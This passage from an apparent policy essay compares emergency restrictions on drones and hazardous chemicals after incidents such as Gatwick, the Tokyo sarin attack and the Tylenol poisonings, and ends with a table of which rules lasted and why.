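John Taylor, a model aircraft hobbyist, challenged the registration rule and argued the case himself. In 2012 Congress had told the FAA that it "may not promulgate any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft", meaning one flown within sight as a hobby. In *Taylor v. Huerta*, Kavanaugh (2017) wrote for a unanimous federal appeals court that the rule plainly broke this prohibition. The FAA had argued that the law always required owners to register aircraft and that it had merely stopped exempting models. The court rejected this argument because the rule imposed new fees, duties and penalties, including up to three years in prison, on people who had never had to deal with the agency before.

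Public comment would not have saved the rule, because the FAA had already received objections based on the 2012 law and went ahead anyway. The Heritage Foundation's *Federal Drone Registry Declared Unlawful*, written by critics who had raised the same objection in 2015, blames a rushed process. But the agency seems to have knowingly taken a legal risk.

#### Why it came back

The court ruled on 19 May 2017, and on 12 December President Trump signed a law restoring registration. Registration returned quickly mainly because the court had objected only to the FAA's lack of authority. Kavanaugh accepted that registration might make flying somewhat safer and noted that Congress was free to change the 2012 law. By contrast, the Supreme Court relied on the Constitution when it struck down the Communications Decency Act's ban on indecent material, and Congress cannot amend the Constitution with an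 ordinary bill.

The register also stayed in place after the court vacated the registration requirement for model aircraft. *DC Circuit Shoots Down Drone Regulations* (Spivak and Deeks, 2017) reports that it held 836,577 registrations, 764,830 of them from hobbyists. The FAA kept the website open and continued to encourage people to register, according to the Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *Federal Court of Appeals Vacates Registration Requirement for Model Aircraft*. Restoring the rule therefore required almost no new work. Hobbyists also had little reason to campaign against it, since registering took a few minutes and cost only $5.

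Spivak and Deeks thought the hobby groups that had won the 2012 exemption might defend it. But they also saw that the White House was asking Congress for powers to track and destroy drones, and that legislators who accepted that drones were a threat could hardly object to a register. Congress then put registration into the annual defence bill, which also let the military destroy drones near its bases. *Just in Time for the Holidays, Drone Registration is Back* (2017), a law firm's alert, describes the provision as tucked into a 740-page Act. A hobbyist's representative in Congress would have had to oppose military funding to stop it.

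The repair was crude. Roberson (2017), in *New Drone Provisions Enacted Through National Defense Legislation*, points out that Congress identified the restored 2015 text by its publication date, so the FAA could not change the rule without losing the new legal protection. Congress solved this in October 2018 by repealing the 2012 prohibition. The FAA could then add a short safety test for hobbyists and, later, remote identification, which made the register useful for more than tracing the owners of crashed drones.

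### India's ban and the permits that replaced it

India, by contrast, started with a ban. In October 2014 its regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), forbade anyone outside government to launch a civilian drone for any purpose. DGCA's *Use of Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV)/ Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* (2014) gives the reasons as growing public interest, the lack of international standards, crowded skies over cities and a threat to security. It cites no incident, so this was a capability scare, though a quiet one. *Fast-Tracking the Flight of India's Drone Industry* (Vats, 2022) reports that Amazon had to stop preparing to test drone deliveries.

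The ban was to last until the DGCA had written proper rules, which took four years. The aviation ministry blamed the speed of technical change and the lack of foreign rules worth copying. Meanwhile, people kept importing and flying drones, and the Observer Research Foundation's *India's attempts at regulating civilian UAVs* (2016) concluded that the regulator could not enforce its ban. The ban had stopped Amazon, which had a reputation to protect, but not people willing to ignore it. Vats adds that the drones people did fly met no safety standard.

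The first rules to replace India's ban legalised drones from 1 December 2018. Conventus Law (2018) describes them as an attempt to regulate drones much like ordinary civil aircraft. They divided the country into green zones for free flight, yellow zones for flight with approval and red zones where flight was banned. Pilots were to get every permission through a website called DigitalSky, and a "No Permission – No Take-off" system was to keep drones on the ground until approval arrived. But the government had not finished building DigitalSky when the rules took effect. The site had serious software faults and its zone map did not work.

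The next set of rules, the Ministry of Civil Aviation's *Unmanned Aircraft System Rules, 2021* (2021), came out in March 2021 after a public consultation. It graded drones into five weight classes, from "nano" (up to 250 grams) to "large" (over 150 kilograms), but in practice almost no drones qualified for the lowest class. A nano drone counted as the next class up if it could fly faster than 15 metres a second, or beyond the limits of 15 metres in height and 100 metres in range. Most palm-sized camera drones can climb much higher than 15 metres, so their owners would need the equipment required for a heavier machine, including a tracking system and all-round collision avoidance. Importers, makers, traders, owners and operators each needed an authorisation, which also required security clearance. Vats counts about 25 permissions and 72 kinds of fee, with no deadline for officials to reply.

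Kaul reports in *A New Dawn* that some Indian manufacturers were happy with the take-off system because it discouraged big foreign brands from selling in India. But most of the industry complained, and in August 2021 the government replaced the March rules with much lighter ones.

The Drone Rules of August 2021 cut the number of forms from 25 to 5 and the kinds of fee from 72 to 4. According to Mukul, in *India’s new drone rules*, the licence fee for flying a large drone fell from 3,000 rupees to 100, and the yellow zone around an airport shrank from 45 km to 12 km, a fourteenfold reduction in area if the airport is treated as a point. JURIST's *India civil aviation ministry announces liberalized drone rules* notes that owners no longer need a security check before registering, and that people flying drones of up to 2 kilograms for pleasure need no pilot's licence. A new map marked up to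 90% of Indian airspace as green to a height of 400 feet (about 120 metres). The March and August rules both graded drones by weight and place, so the grading did not make the later rules workable. The difference was that officials asked less of people in the lower grades.

The reform has weak points. In February 2022 the government banned imports of foreign drones except for defence, security and research, so the liberal rules mostly benefit people who buy Indian ones. The rules also rely on owners to certify their own information. DGCA's *Initiation of Proceedings for Cancellation of Registration of Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* (2025) reports that people had been using self-certification to register illegally imported drones. In response, the regulator started cancelling those registrations, and in August 2025 it was still applying the 2021 rules to everyone else.

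#### Why the attack at Jammu did not stop the reform

On 27 June 2021 two drones dropped explosives on an Indian air force station at Jammu, near the border with Pakistan, and slightly injured two airmen. The government was about to loosen its drone rules, and a return to the ban would not have been surprising after the attack. The ministry still published its draft of the lighter rules less than three weeks later.

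The attack had happened under the strict rules. India required authorisations and clearances from every importer, trader and owner, but the attackers were never going to apply for them. Tightening the rules would mainly have burdened the companies already complaining about them. A separate framework from 2019 also dealt with hostile drones. Kaul, who welcomed the reform "in spite of" the attack, wanted the government to respond with anti-drone systems at airports and other important sites. The new rules kept the no-fly red zones.

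The government also had its own reasons to want more civilian drones, whereas in 2014 few people in government would have missed them. Vats notes that the government was the largest user of privately made drones, which officials flew to survey land, deliver vaccines and drive off locusts. Ministers also hoped to make India a global centre for the drone industry by 2030.

The ministers did not publish their reasoning, so these explanations are inferred from the circumstances. The attack did lead to blunt restrictions nearby. Within about a week, officials in several districts of Jammu and Kashmir, including Srinagar, banned people from keeping or flying drones. Nobody died in the attack, and the national reform might well have been delayed if the bombs had hit a crowded barracks.

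### Gatwick and the question of whether there was a drone

On the evening of 19 December 2018, staff at Gatwick, Britain's second-busiest airport, reported drones near the runway. The airport stopped flights until early on 21 December, apart from one brief reopening. Airlines cancelled or diverted about 1,000 flights, disrupting Christmas travel for some 140,000 people.

Police never found a drone or a culprit. They arrested a local couple, released them without charge and later paid them £200,000. Within days a senior detective said there might not have been any drone at all, a remark the force then disowned, and the chief constable accepted that some witnesses might have seen the police's own drones. When the force closed the investigation in September 2019, it still considered 109 of the 129 reported sightings credible, including some by a pilot and airport staff. These witnesses knew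 what aircraft look like, but they were looking for a drone, mostly in the dark, and nobody produced a convincing photograph in a place full of cameras and phones. It remains unclear whether there was a drone.

On 13 March 2019, twelve weeks after the closure, the government extended the no-fly zone around airports. The old zone, in force only since July 2018, reached 1 km from an airport's boundary. The new one is a circle with a radius of two or two and a half nautical miles (3.7 or 4.6 km) around the runway, plus a strip 5 km long and 1 km wide beyond each end. Drone pilots can fly inside the zone with permission from the airport or its air traffic controllers.

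The extension did not outlaw anything that witnesses reported at Gatwick, since a drone over the runway was already illegal. It makes more sense as a correction to the original distance. An airliner usually descends at an angle of three degrees and crosses the start of the runway at a height of about 15 metres. Its height at distance *d* is therefore about

15 m + *d* × tan 3°,

which means that it drops below 120 metres, the legal ceiling for drones, about 2 km before the runway. A limit of 1 km from the boundary left part of that stretch open, so a hobbyist obeying every rule could have met a landing aircraft. The wider zone closes the gap and would be sensible even if there was never a drone at Gatwick.

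The British government responded to the incident by redrawing a boundary rather than grounding drones nationally. It could do so partly because Parliament had already legislated for registration, which became compulsory in November 2019. The zones remain, and since January 2026 most pilots of drones weighing 100 grams or more have had to register or pass a test. The threshold was previously 250 grams. Remote identification is being phased in until 2028.

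### Denmark's five-day ban

Denmark already had graded rules under EU law when Copenhagen Airport suspended flights on 22 September 2025 because of objects in its airspace. Other airports and the air force's main fighter base reported similar incidents over the following days. The prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, called these the most serious hybrid attacks yet on the country's infrastructure. Suspicion fell on Russia, which denied involvement. European leaders were due in Copenhagen for a summit on 1 October. On 28 September, after more sightings at military sites overnight, the government announced a nationwide ban on civilian drone flights from the next day (Silk, 2025, *Denmark bans civil drones after more sightings*).

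The transport ministry's order, *Bekendtgørelse om forbud mod civile droneflyvninger* (2025), applied to every civilian drone of any weight. Breaking it carried a fine or up to two years in prison. It exempted the police, the emergency services and public health flights, and let the minister make further exceptions. The order seems to have been written in haste. The first version covered Denmark's land and outer territorial waters but not the inner ones, so the ministry had to issue an amendment, *Bekendtgørelse om ændring af bekendtgørelse om forbud mod civile droneflyvninger* (2025), on the first day of the ban.

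Danish officials wanted to remove the risk of confusing enemy drones with legal ones, according to The Express Tribune's *Denmark bans all civilian drone flights this week due to EU summit* (2025). They did not expect a hostile pilot to obey the ban, but if lawful pilots stayed on the ground, any drone still in the air would be suspect. This is a much better argument for a broad rule than the usual one, because the lawful flights were themselves part of the problem.

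Confusion was certainly a danger. The military's own review, Forsvarskommandoen's *Resume af evaluering af Forsvarets indsats ifm. luftobservationer* (2026), counts nearly 200 reports from its units between 22 September and 6 October. It concludes that drones were present in several cases but very probably not in all of them, and that one object might have been a glider. On 28 September soldiers at a training area fired 43 shots at a presumed drone. Reports also rose as the military posted more people to watch the sky, and nobody knew how many drones flew over its bases in a normal week. A ban on civilian drones could prevent only some of the false alarms, because gliders, distant airliners and nervous observers can also cause them.

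Nobody can measure how many reports the ban prevented. The military stopped labelling every report a "drone incident" on 29 September, the day the ban began, and started checking reports more strictly the next day, so any fall in the count could have come from the ban or from these changes. In June 2026, the police closed their nine-month investigation into the airport closure without proving that drones had been there or ruling it out (Jeppesen and Rasmussen, 2026, *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown*).

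#### The value of an end date

The order set its own repeal for 4 October, the day after the meetings in Copenhagen ended. This was a *sunset clause*, a provision that ends a law on a set date unless someone renews it. To keep drones grounded, ministers would have had to sign a new order and find a reason other than the summit. The ban had been over for nine months when the police admitted how little they knew.

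India's 2014 ban was also temporary, but it was to end when the regulator, the DGCA, finished its work. The DGCA therefore controlled how long the ban lasted, and delay did it no harm, while people who wanted to use drones had to wait. A fixed end date removes that control because it arrives whether or not officials are ready. Denmark's date was easy to choose, but an official facing a threat with no known end has to guess, and may set too short a ban or renew it out of habit.

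#### What Denmark wants instead

In January 2026 the Danish government published a draft strategy that would let the authorities deal with suspicious drones without grounding useful ones, according to DOI's *New drone airspace to strengthen safety and prevent drone shutdowns* (2026). Denmark sent the detailed draft ordinance to the European Commission on 25 June, the day the police closed their case. Its main new requirement, summarised in the Commission's *Notification of a draft text from a Member State* (2026), is that drones over 250 grams would have to use remote identification everywhere in the country, and lighter ones would need it near airports, military sites and other sensitive places. EU law already requires remote identification for many new drones but not for older or home-built ones.

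Remote identification serves the same purpose as the ban, because it lets officials tell lawful drones from others, but it allows lawful drones to keep flying. A hostile pilot would switch the signal off or never install it, so officials also need sensors that can detect drones that send no signal. The military's review found that Denmark had too few of these sensors. Without them, an officer who sees a light in the sky and receives no signal cannot tell a hostile drone from a glider.

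Owners of older drones would have to pay to add equipment or replace them. FRI, the association of Danish consulting engineers, accepts the need for identification, particularly in sensitive areas, but is worried about the proposed requirement. Danish officials considered voluntary use and information campaigns and rejected both as insufficient. They are probably right about sensitive areas, where one unidentified drone can close an airport. The case is weaker for a surveyor's old drone over farmland, far from likely targets, and there the draft distinguishes between drones only by weight.

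## Chemicals and why some restrictions last

Chemicals are even easier to grade than drones because an inspector can weigh what is in a tank, test its concentration and look up both figures on a list. Governments have adopted chemical rules after poisonings, bombings and industrial accidents, and several have lasted thirty or forty years. However, the US government has still not issued one rule that was due in 2008, and another lapsed in 2023 although the House had voted almost unanimously to keep it.

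### Lists, thresholds and inspectors

The rules that last tend to share three features. They list the substances covered, so a plant manager can look them up instead of guessing what a court might think, the way platforms' lawyers had to with FOSTA. They set thresholds that exempt small quantities or weak mixtures. And inspectors visit sites to check that the tanks match the paperwork.

The EU's rules on major industrial accidents are a good example of the arithmetic. Each listed substance has its own threshold, and a site that holds several similar hazards adds up the fractions. The rules cover the site if

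q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + … ≥ 1,

where q is the amount of each substance on site and Q is its threshold. The lower threshold is 10 tonnes for chlorine and 50 tonnes for ammonia. A site with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of ammonia is under both limits, but 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so the rules apply. Without the sum, a company could avoid them by holding slightly less than the threshold of a dozen dangerous substances.

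Thresholds also make inspection manageable. GAO's *Chemical Security* reports that about 45,000 American facilities handled hazardous chemicals in 2023, and that officials had classed about 3,200 of them, or 7%, as high-risk. Inspectors were supposed to visit those every two years. Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* puts the number of inspectors at roughly 100, so each had about 16 visits to make a year. If the programme had covered all 45,000 facilities on the same schedule, each inspector would have had to make about 225 visits a year, nearly one every working day.

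Large chemical companies can afford to comply, and some have reasons to prefer regulation to no regulation. A single national standard spares them from following different local ones, and a safety officer's salary is a smaller share of costs at a big plant than at a small competitor. Once a company has paid for fences and training, repealing the rule saves it little and helps rivals that have not yet spent the money.

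### The Tylenol poisonings

In the autumn of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking capsules of Tylenol, a common painkiller, that somebody had laced with cyanide. The House of Representatives held a hearing two weeks after the first deaths, according to HeinOnline's *Poison on the Shelves* (2020). On 5 November, a little over five weeks after the deaths began, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a rule requiring most medicines on open sale to have packaging that visibly showed if anyone had opened it.

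The FDA could act that quickly because manufacturers had used such packaging in some form since the early 1900s. Manufacturers also wanted a rule, because the killer had made people afraid of an ordinary product. Johnson & Johnson, which made Tylenol, announced a box with glued flaps, a plastic ring around the bottle's neck and a foil seal, as WTKR's *How an unsolved murder mystery changed our pill bottles* (2018) describes. The federal rule also overrode the packaging requirements that states and cities had begun to issue, so companies had to meet only one standard.

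The rule was narrow. It exempted skin products, toothpaste, insulin and throat lozenges, and it did not limit who could buy painkillers. It also protected people without the police having to catch the killer, which they never did. Congress made tampering with consumer products a federal crime in 1983, but that law helps only if someone can find the culprit.

People went on dying from poisoned capsules, though in smaller numbers. Three deaths in 1986 led the FDA to require extra protection for capsules in 1989, and two more followed in 1991. In the 1991 case, the package had met every standard and showed obvious signs of tampering that the buyers had not noticed. FDA's *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-the-Counter Human Drug Products* (1998) therefore required companies to seal every capsule and replaced the word "tamper-resistant" on labels with "tamper-evident", so that customers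 would know they still had to check for tampering.

Some members of the public asked the FDA to ban the capsules or keep them behind the pharmacy counter. The FDA refused because many people find capsules easier to swallow, some medicines are unstable as tablets, and customers who believed the danger was over might stop checking other products. The FDA credits the 1982 rule with greatly reducing the risk. This is plausible, but there were too few deaths to prove it, and Johnson & Johnson also moved customers from capsules to solid tablets. The rule has survived for 44 years because it costs little per bottle and the FDA fixed its weak points one at a time.

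### Sarin in Tokyo

On 20 March 1995, members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on three Tokyo subway lines. Ahmed (2025) reports that 13 people died and more than 5,000 sought medical care. At the time, Japan had no law against making chemical weapons. Victor Sidel, a professor of social medicine, argued that this had made it hard for the police to investigate an earlier suspected release.

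Japan's parliament passed a chemical weapons law on 5 April, sixteen days after the attack. Work on the law almost certainly began before the attack, because Japan had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 and needed such a law to join it. The attack probably sped up the passage of a text that officials already had. *Chemical Weapons*, from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, explains that the controls on sarin and similar substances took effect on 5 May, two years before the treaty came into force.

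Parliament passed a second law on 19 April, aimed specifically at sarin and similar substances. *Wednesday, April 19* (1995), a private news digest, objected that it banned "other deadly substances" without explicitly exempting the thousands of toxic chemicals that industry uses. A digest written on the day is weak evidence of how the law worked, but the objection points to a contrast with the treaty law, which followed years of negotiation over which industrial chemicals to watch and how closely.

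They did this with three lists, or schedules. The first contains substances with almost no peaceful use, and the third contains chemicals that industry uses in large quantities. A plant has to declare its production of a chemical on the third list only if it makes more than 30 tonnes a year, and international inspectors may visit the larger producers. Lists go out of date, so the treaty also bans any toxic chemical that somebody intends to use as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. Members can also amend the lists, and in 2019 they added a family of nerve agents that attackers had used in Salisbury, England, the year before.

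The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention were thinking mainly of armies. Smith (1995), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Tool for Combating Chemical Terrorism*, argued after the Tokyo attack that much of the treaty would also work against terrorists. Member states have to make it a crime for any person or company to produce chemical weapons, which lets police intervene before an attack. These laws also remove an excuse for refusing extradition, since the suspect's conduct is a crime in both countries. Each government can choose its own methods of preventing production, such as better customs checks or licences for buyers. In December 2001, after the September 11 attacks, the treaty's governing body set up a permanent working group on terrorism.

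The treaty now has 193 members. Large chemical firms supported it in the 1990s, partly because it restricts trade in some listed chemicals with countries that stay out. Japan's ministry describes its policy as enforcing the law rigorously without burdening industry unnecessarily. A treaty is also harder to leave than a national law is to repeal, because a country that left would have to explain its reasons to the other members.

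### American fertiliser

On the day Japan's parliament passed its sarin law, Timothy McVeigh blew up a federal building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people. The main explosive was ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser. Congress passed an antiterrorism law the following April, but it ordered only a study of fertiliser and similar chemicals. The law's best-known provisions limited appeals by prisoners, including those on death row.

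Congress first regulated ammonium nitrate sales in December 2007, more than twelve years after the bombing, through a section of a large spending law. At the time, a former federal explosives official told the Los Angeles Times that the law did not guarantee any security, according to American City & County's *Ammonium Nitrate Law Passes With Hesitation*. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had to issue a final rule by 27 December 2008, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Long Awaited Ammonium Nitrate Security Regulations Announced*.

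DHS published a proposal in August 2011, almost three years after the final rule was due. Buyers and sellers would register and be checked against the government's list of suspected terrorists. Each approved person would get a number, and dealers could sell only to people who showed one with photo identification or proved they were acting for an approved buyer. Dealers would keep records for two years. Public comments closed in December 2011, and Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, found DHS still reviewing them years later. A study of explosive ingredients followed in 2017 and a technical report on ammonium nitrate in 2019. *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program*, a web page from CISA, the DHS agency responsible for the rule, still calls the rule "proposed". The expired deadlines remain in federal law, according to PolicyRisk's *Deadlines for Regulations*, a copy of the statute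 updated in April 2026.

Officials have not explained the delay, but the proposal lacked some of the features that helped other chemical rules. It covered a single substance and clearly defined a sale, but it would have applied to every farmer who bought a bag and every rural dealer who sold one. Those dealers are small businesses with no security staff. No large company stood to gain, and the victims' families had no deadline they could enforce. The 2017 study also compared many other ingredients of home-made explosives, which raised the question of why DHS should register every buyer of one chemical if a bomber could use another.

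One other federal programme covered ammonium nitrate, but only while it was held at a facility. Occupational Health & Safety's *DHS Setting Up Ammonium Nitrate Regulatory Program* (2008) notes that it did not control sales or transfers, the easiest ways for a bomber to get the chemical.

### Explosives precursors in Europe

The EU restricted many ingredients at once. In 2013, eight years after suicide bombers attacked London with home-made devices, it adopted its first common limits on *explosives precursors*, ordinary chemicals that people can misuse to make explosives. Terrorists used home-made explosives again in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016 and Manchester in 2017. After the Paris and Brussels attacks, the European Commission concluded that the chemicals were still too easy to get. In 2019 the EU replaced the rules with a stricter regulation, which has applied since February 2021.

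For most of the restricted chemicals, the regulation's rules depend on concentration. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chemical has a general limit of 10% and an upper limit of 30%. Anyone may buy an 8% solution. A hobbyist who wants 20% needs a licence, and only some countries offer one. No member of the public may buy 40%, because above the upper limit the risk of misuse outweighs what *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) calls the "negligible legitimate use". Businesses can buy any strength, but the seller must check their identity, their trade and whether the planned use fits that trade. European Parliament's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors* (2019) adds that sellers must keep these details for 18 months and report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. They need not repeat the check for a regular customer within a year unless an order is unusual.

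Before granting a licence, officials consider whether the applicant needs the chemical, whether a weaker solution would do, and whether the applicant has a criminal record. Most governments have avoided this work. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists national measures for the 27 EU countries and Norway. Of these, 17 have a prohibition and 8 have some form of licensing, though one of the 8 licenses only one substance and another only three. The remaining three countries' entries do not specify. Private buyers in most of these countries therefore cannot get a licence for the middle band. A prohibition is blunter than the regulation requires, but it does not apply to businesses or weak solutions, and few households need the strong ones.

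Nobody can say how many attacks the limits have prevented, because regulators cannot count the people who gave up after a shop turned them away. Bombers still succeeded several times under the 2013 rules, including in Lyon in 2019. The reports of suspicious purchases may be as valuable as the limits, because they may alert the police to a bomber who tries to buy a restricted chemical.

The regulation has a review date but no expiry date. *Article 21 Evaluation* required the Commission to evaluate it by 2 February 2026. According to Europalov's *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff (revisjonsforslag 2024)*, the Commission announced a revision in July 2024 and consulted the public until June 2025. The evaluation was still under way in November 2025. Even if the review is late, sellers' duties continue until the EU changes them.

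### Seveso and Bhopal

Accidents have produced some of the oldest chemical rules. In July 1976, a factory near the Italian town of Seveso released a cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic pollutant. Nobody died immediately, but officials evacuated more than 600 people and doctors treated about 2,000. In December 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. When another Union Carbide plant leaked in West Virginia the next August, sending more than 100 people to hospital, Americans could no longer think of such leaks as a foreign danger.

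| | EU Seveso directives | US right-to-know law |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 1982, replaced in 1996 and 2012 | 1986 |
| Main duty on companies | Prevent major accidents and plan for them | Tell officials and the public what is on site and what escapes |
| Grading | Two tiers, by quantity of listed substances | Reporting thresholds for listed substances |
| Who checks | Government inspectors, normally every year at upper-tier sites and every three years at lower-tier ones | Federal officials, with local planners, neighbours and journalists reading the reports |
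| Present state | In force at about 12,000 sites | In force, with about 21,000 facilities reporting releases each year |

The EU has kept the Seveso rules going by revising them after new disasters. It tightened limits in the 1980s after Bhopal. After an ammonium nitrate explosion killed about 30 people in Toulouse in 2001, the EU lowered its thresholds for the chemical in a little over two years, while DHS has spent fifteen years on its proposal. The EU had a somewhat easier task, since it was regulating factories and warehouses, not farmers, and only had to change numbers in a table that inspectors already used. An existing list is useful after an accident because regulators can amend it quickly.

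The American law restricts almost nothing. Congress passed it as part of a renewal of Superfund, the clean-up law that followed Love Canal. Companies that make or use large amounts of listed chemicals must report each year how much they release, and the government publishes the figures. Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half in just over a decade. Some of that fall came from other pollution laws and from changes in how companies estimated releases, but embarrassment probably contributed, since several large firms promised cuts soon after the first figures came out. In 2006 the Environmental Protection Agency let more companies file a shorter form. People who had grown used to having the information objected, and Congress reversed the change in 2009.

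Publishing information about hazards works better against accidents than against deliberate misuse. A map of dangerous sites helps neighbours prepare for a leak, but it could also help a terrorist choose a target. For this reason, Congress restricted access in 1999 to companies' descriptions of their worst possible accidents. A government that applied the right-to-know model to a technology open to deliberate misuse would have to decide which reports to keep from the public.

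### The Delaney Clause

A rule without a threshold can also last. In 1958 Congress required companies to show that food additives were safe before selling them. James Delaney, a New York congressman who had led an inquiry into chemicals in food, secured a clause that forbade officials to approve any additive "found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal". The clause bans such a substance from food at any dose, even if it causes tumours in rats only at enormous doses.

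The rule was reasonable in 1958. Scientists could not estimate a safe dose of a carcinogen, and Delaney did not trust regulators to resist pressure from industry. Many additives also do little beyond making food look better, so banning one is a small loss. But chemists in 1958 typically measured residues in parts per million, and within a few decades they could find parts per billion or less. The Delaney Clause therefore became stricter as laboratory instruments improved, unlike the old limits on encryption, which became weaker as computers improved.

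Officials and legislators made exceptions when the clause threatened something people wanted. In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban the sweetener saccharin after Canadian researchers found bladder tumours in rats. Dieters and diabetics protested, and Congress suspended the ban, then repeatedly renewed the suspension. In 1982 the FDA decided that the clause did not apply to a safe additive that contained a trace of a carcinogen. It later approved two dyes that were carcinogens themselves, one with an estimated lifetime risk of 1 in 19 billion, but in 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the clause allowed no exception for trivial risks.

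Pesticides were the hardest case. The clause applied when processing concentrated a residue above the legal limit for the raw crop, so a residue could be legal on a fresh tomato and illegal in tomato paste. In 1987 the National Research Council described a paradox in which the clause could keep a new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk off the market while farmers continued to use older, more dangerous ones that officials had approved without proper testing.

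The Environmental Protection Agency tried to ignore negligible risks, but another appeals court stopped it in 1992. Farmers and pesticide makers then faced losing many products, and environmental groups wanted better protection for children than the clause gave them. In 1996, seven years after the Alar scare, Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause, with no votes against the change in the House. The new law required a "reasonable certainty" that no harm would result from residues, with an extra margin of safety for children.

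The clause had applied to pesticides for 38 years, and it still applies to food additives, dyes and animal drugs. In January 2025 the FDA used it to withdraw approval of Red No. 3, a food dye, because it had caused cancer in male rats. The agency said the process that produced the tumours does not occur in humans, but under the clause this made no difference. The FDA gave food manufacturers until January 2027 to comply.

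The exceptions probably helped the clause survive. Each one satisfied the people who were complaining most, and the remaining companies usually had other dyes or flavourings to sell. Opponents of repeal would also have accused legislators who supported it of voting for cancer-causing chemicals in food. The 1996 reform succeeded once both sides disliked the clause and could present its replacement as protection for children.

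### How a supported security programme lapsed

The September 2001 attacks raised fears that terrorists might attack a chemical plant or steal chemicals from one. No such attack had happened in the United States, so this was a capability scare. In 2006 Congress gave DHS temporary authority over security at high-risk sites, and the next year DHS set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards.

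The programme had the usual features of a durable chemical rule. It listed more than 300 chemicals with threshold quantities, according to HSToday's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess*. High-risk sites had to meet 18 standards covering areas such as fencing and cybersecurity, but each company wrote its own plan for meeting them. Inspectors then checked the plan against the site, and found unmonitored intrusion alarms, mislabelled chemicals and missing background checks.

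Industry wanted to keep the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS). Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire* quotes two trade associations urging renewal, one of which cited a DHS estimate that facilities had increased their security measures by almost 60%. In Industrial Cyber's *CISA, DHS urge Congress to reauthorize CFATS program, highlighting chemical sector risks*, former DHS official Brian Harrell argued that companies loved the programme because "the standards never mature, nearly no fines are levied" and the costs never rose. The programme also relied on companies to report their own chemicals. DHS had not known about the ammonium nitrate stored at a fertiliser dealer in West, Texas, where an explosion killed 15 people in 2013.

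Congress had never made the authority permanent, only extended it several times, most recently to 27 July 2023. The House voted 409 to 1 for another two years, but the Senate was about to leave for its summer recess and could pass the bill in time only if no senator objected. Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023) reports that Rand Paul, a Republican, objected. The Senate left, and the programme ended. An end date had spared Danish drone pilots a longer ban, but here one ended a programme that nearly everyone involved wanted to keep. Even if the House bill had become law, the authority would have needed another extension by July 2025.

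The most serious loss was the screening of staff and visitors. Companies have no access to the government's terrorist watchlist, so only officials can check a new employee against it. DHS had screened about 500,000 people and found 13 on the list, roughly one in 38,000. The screening cost about $500,000 a year for eight years, or about $300,000 per match. That seems cheap if even one of the 13 planned an attack, but it's possible that none did, since people are put on the list on suspicion. The check may also have deterred some people with terrorist ties from applying.

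Four months after the lapse, CISA estimated that at least 200 more facilities had acquired dangerous chemicals that needed better security. No wave of attacks on chemical plants has followed, but such attacks were rare before the lapse too, so their absence is weak evidence about the programme's value. Officials never formally assessed the lapse's effects.

The programme had still not resumed in September 2026. Companies decide for themselves how much security they need, and CISA offers them voluntary help, though it cut much of this help in 2025. GAO recommended that CISA at least find a way for companies to have staff screened voluntarily, but DHS did not agree, citing the loss of its legal authority.

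Reviving the programme would now take more than a vote in Congress, because CISA's chemical security staff fell from 214 in September 2024 to 52 a year later, and the agency no longer keeps its old inspection records in a form that auditors could readily use. By contrast, the FAA kept the American drone register running after a court struck it down, so Congress was able to restore it within months.

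## What separates lasting rules from repealed ones

Popularity is a poor guide to which restrictions last. The American chemical security programme lapsed even though the industry and nearly the whole House wanted to keep it. FOSTA is still law, although prosecutors hardly use the offence it created. The table compares nineteen rules, ordered by how quickly each followed the event that prompted it, with rules that had no single trigger at the end. It omits Australia's encryption law and Britain's order to Apple because their breadth depends on how officials use a power that is largely hidden from the public.

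| Rule | Trigger | Time to rule | Breadth | Legal form | Who bore the cost | Review or end date | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka's social media block, 2019 | Easter bombings | Hours | Blunt | Government order | Social media users | None | Government lifted it on the ninth day |
| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Report of a jailbreak | 1 day | Blunt | Letter under export law | Anthropic and its customers | None | Government lifted it after 18 days |
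| Denmark's drone ban, 2025 | Sightings at airports | 7 days | Blunt | Ministerial order | Civilian drone pilots | End date | Expired after 5 days |
| Indonesia's Grok block, 2026 | Sexualised images | About a week | Blunt | Ministry order | Grok users | Until X complied | Ministry lifted it after 22 days |
| Japan's chemical weapons law, 1995 | Tokyo sarin attack | 16 days | Targeted | Statute | Chemical companies | Treaty members can amend the lists | In force |
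| Australia's violent material law, 2019 | Christchurch attack | 20 days | Targeted | Statute | Online platforms and hosts | Committee review, 2021 | In force, though the regulator mostly uses a newer law |
| US medicine packaging rule, 1982 | Tylenol poisonings | About 37 days | Targeted | Agency regulation | Medicine makers | None | In force; FDA has tightened it twice |
| UK airport drone zones, 2019 | Gatwick closure | 84 days | Targeted | Government regulation | Pilots near airports | None | In force |
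| US drone register, 2015 | White House crash and pilots' sightings | 329 days from the crash | Blunt but mild | Agency regulation | Hobbyists | None | Court struck it down; Congress restored it |
| US right-to-know law, 1986 | Bhopal leak | About 2 years | Targeted | Statute | Users of listed chemicals | None | In force |
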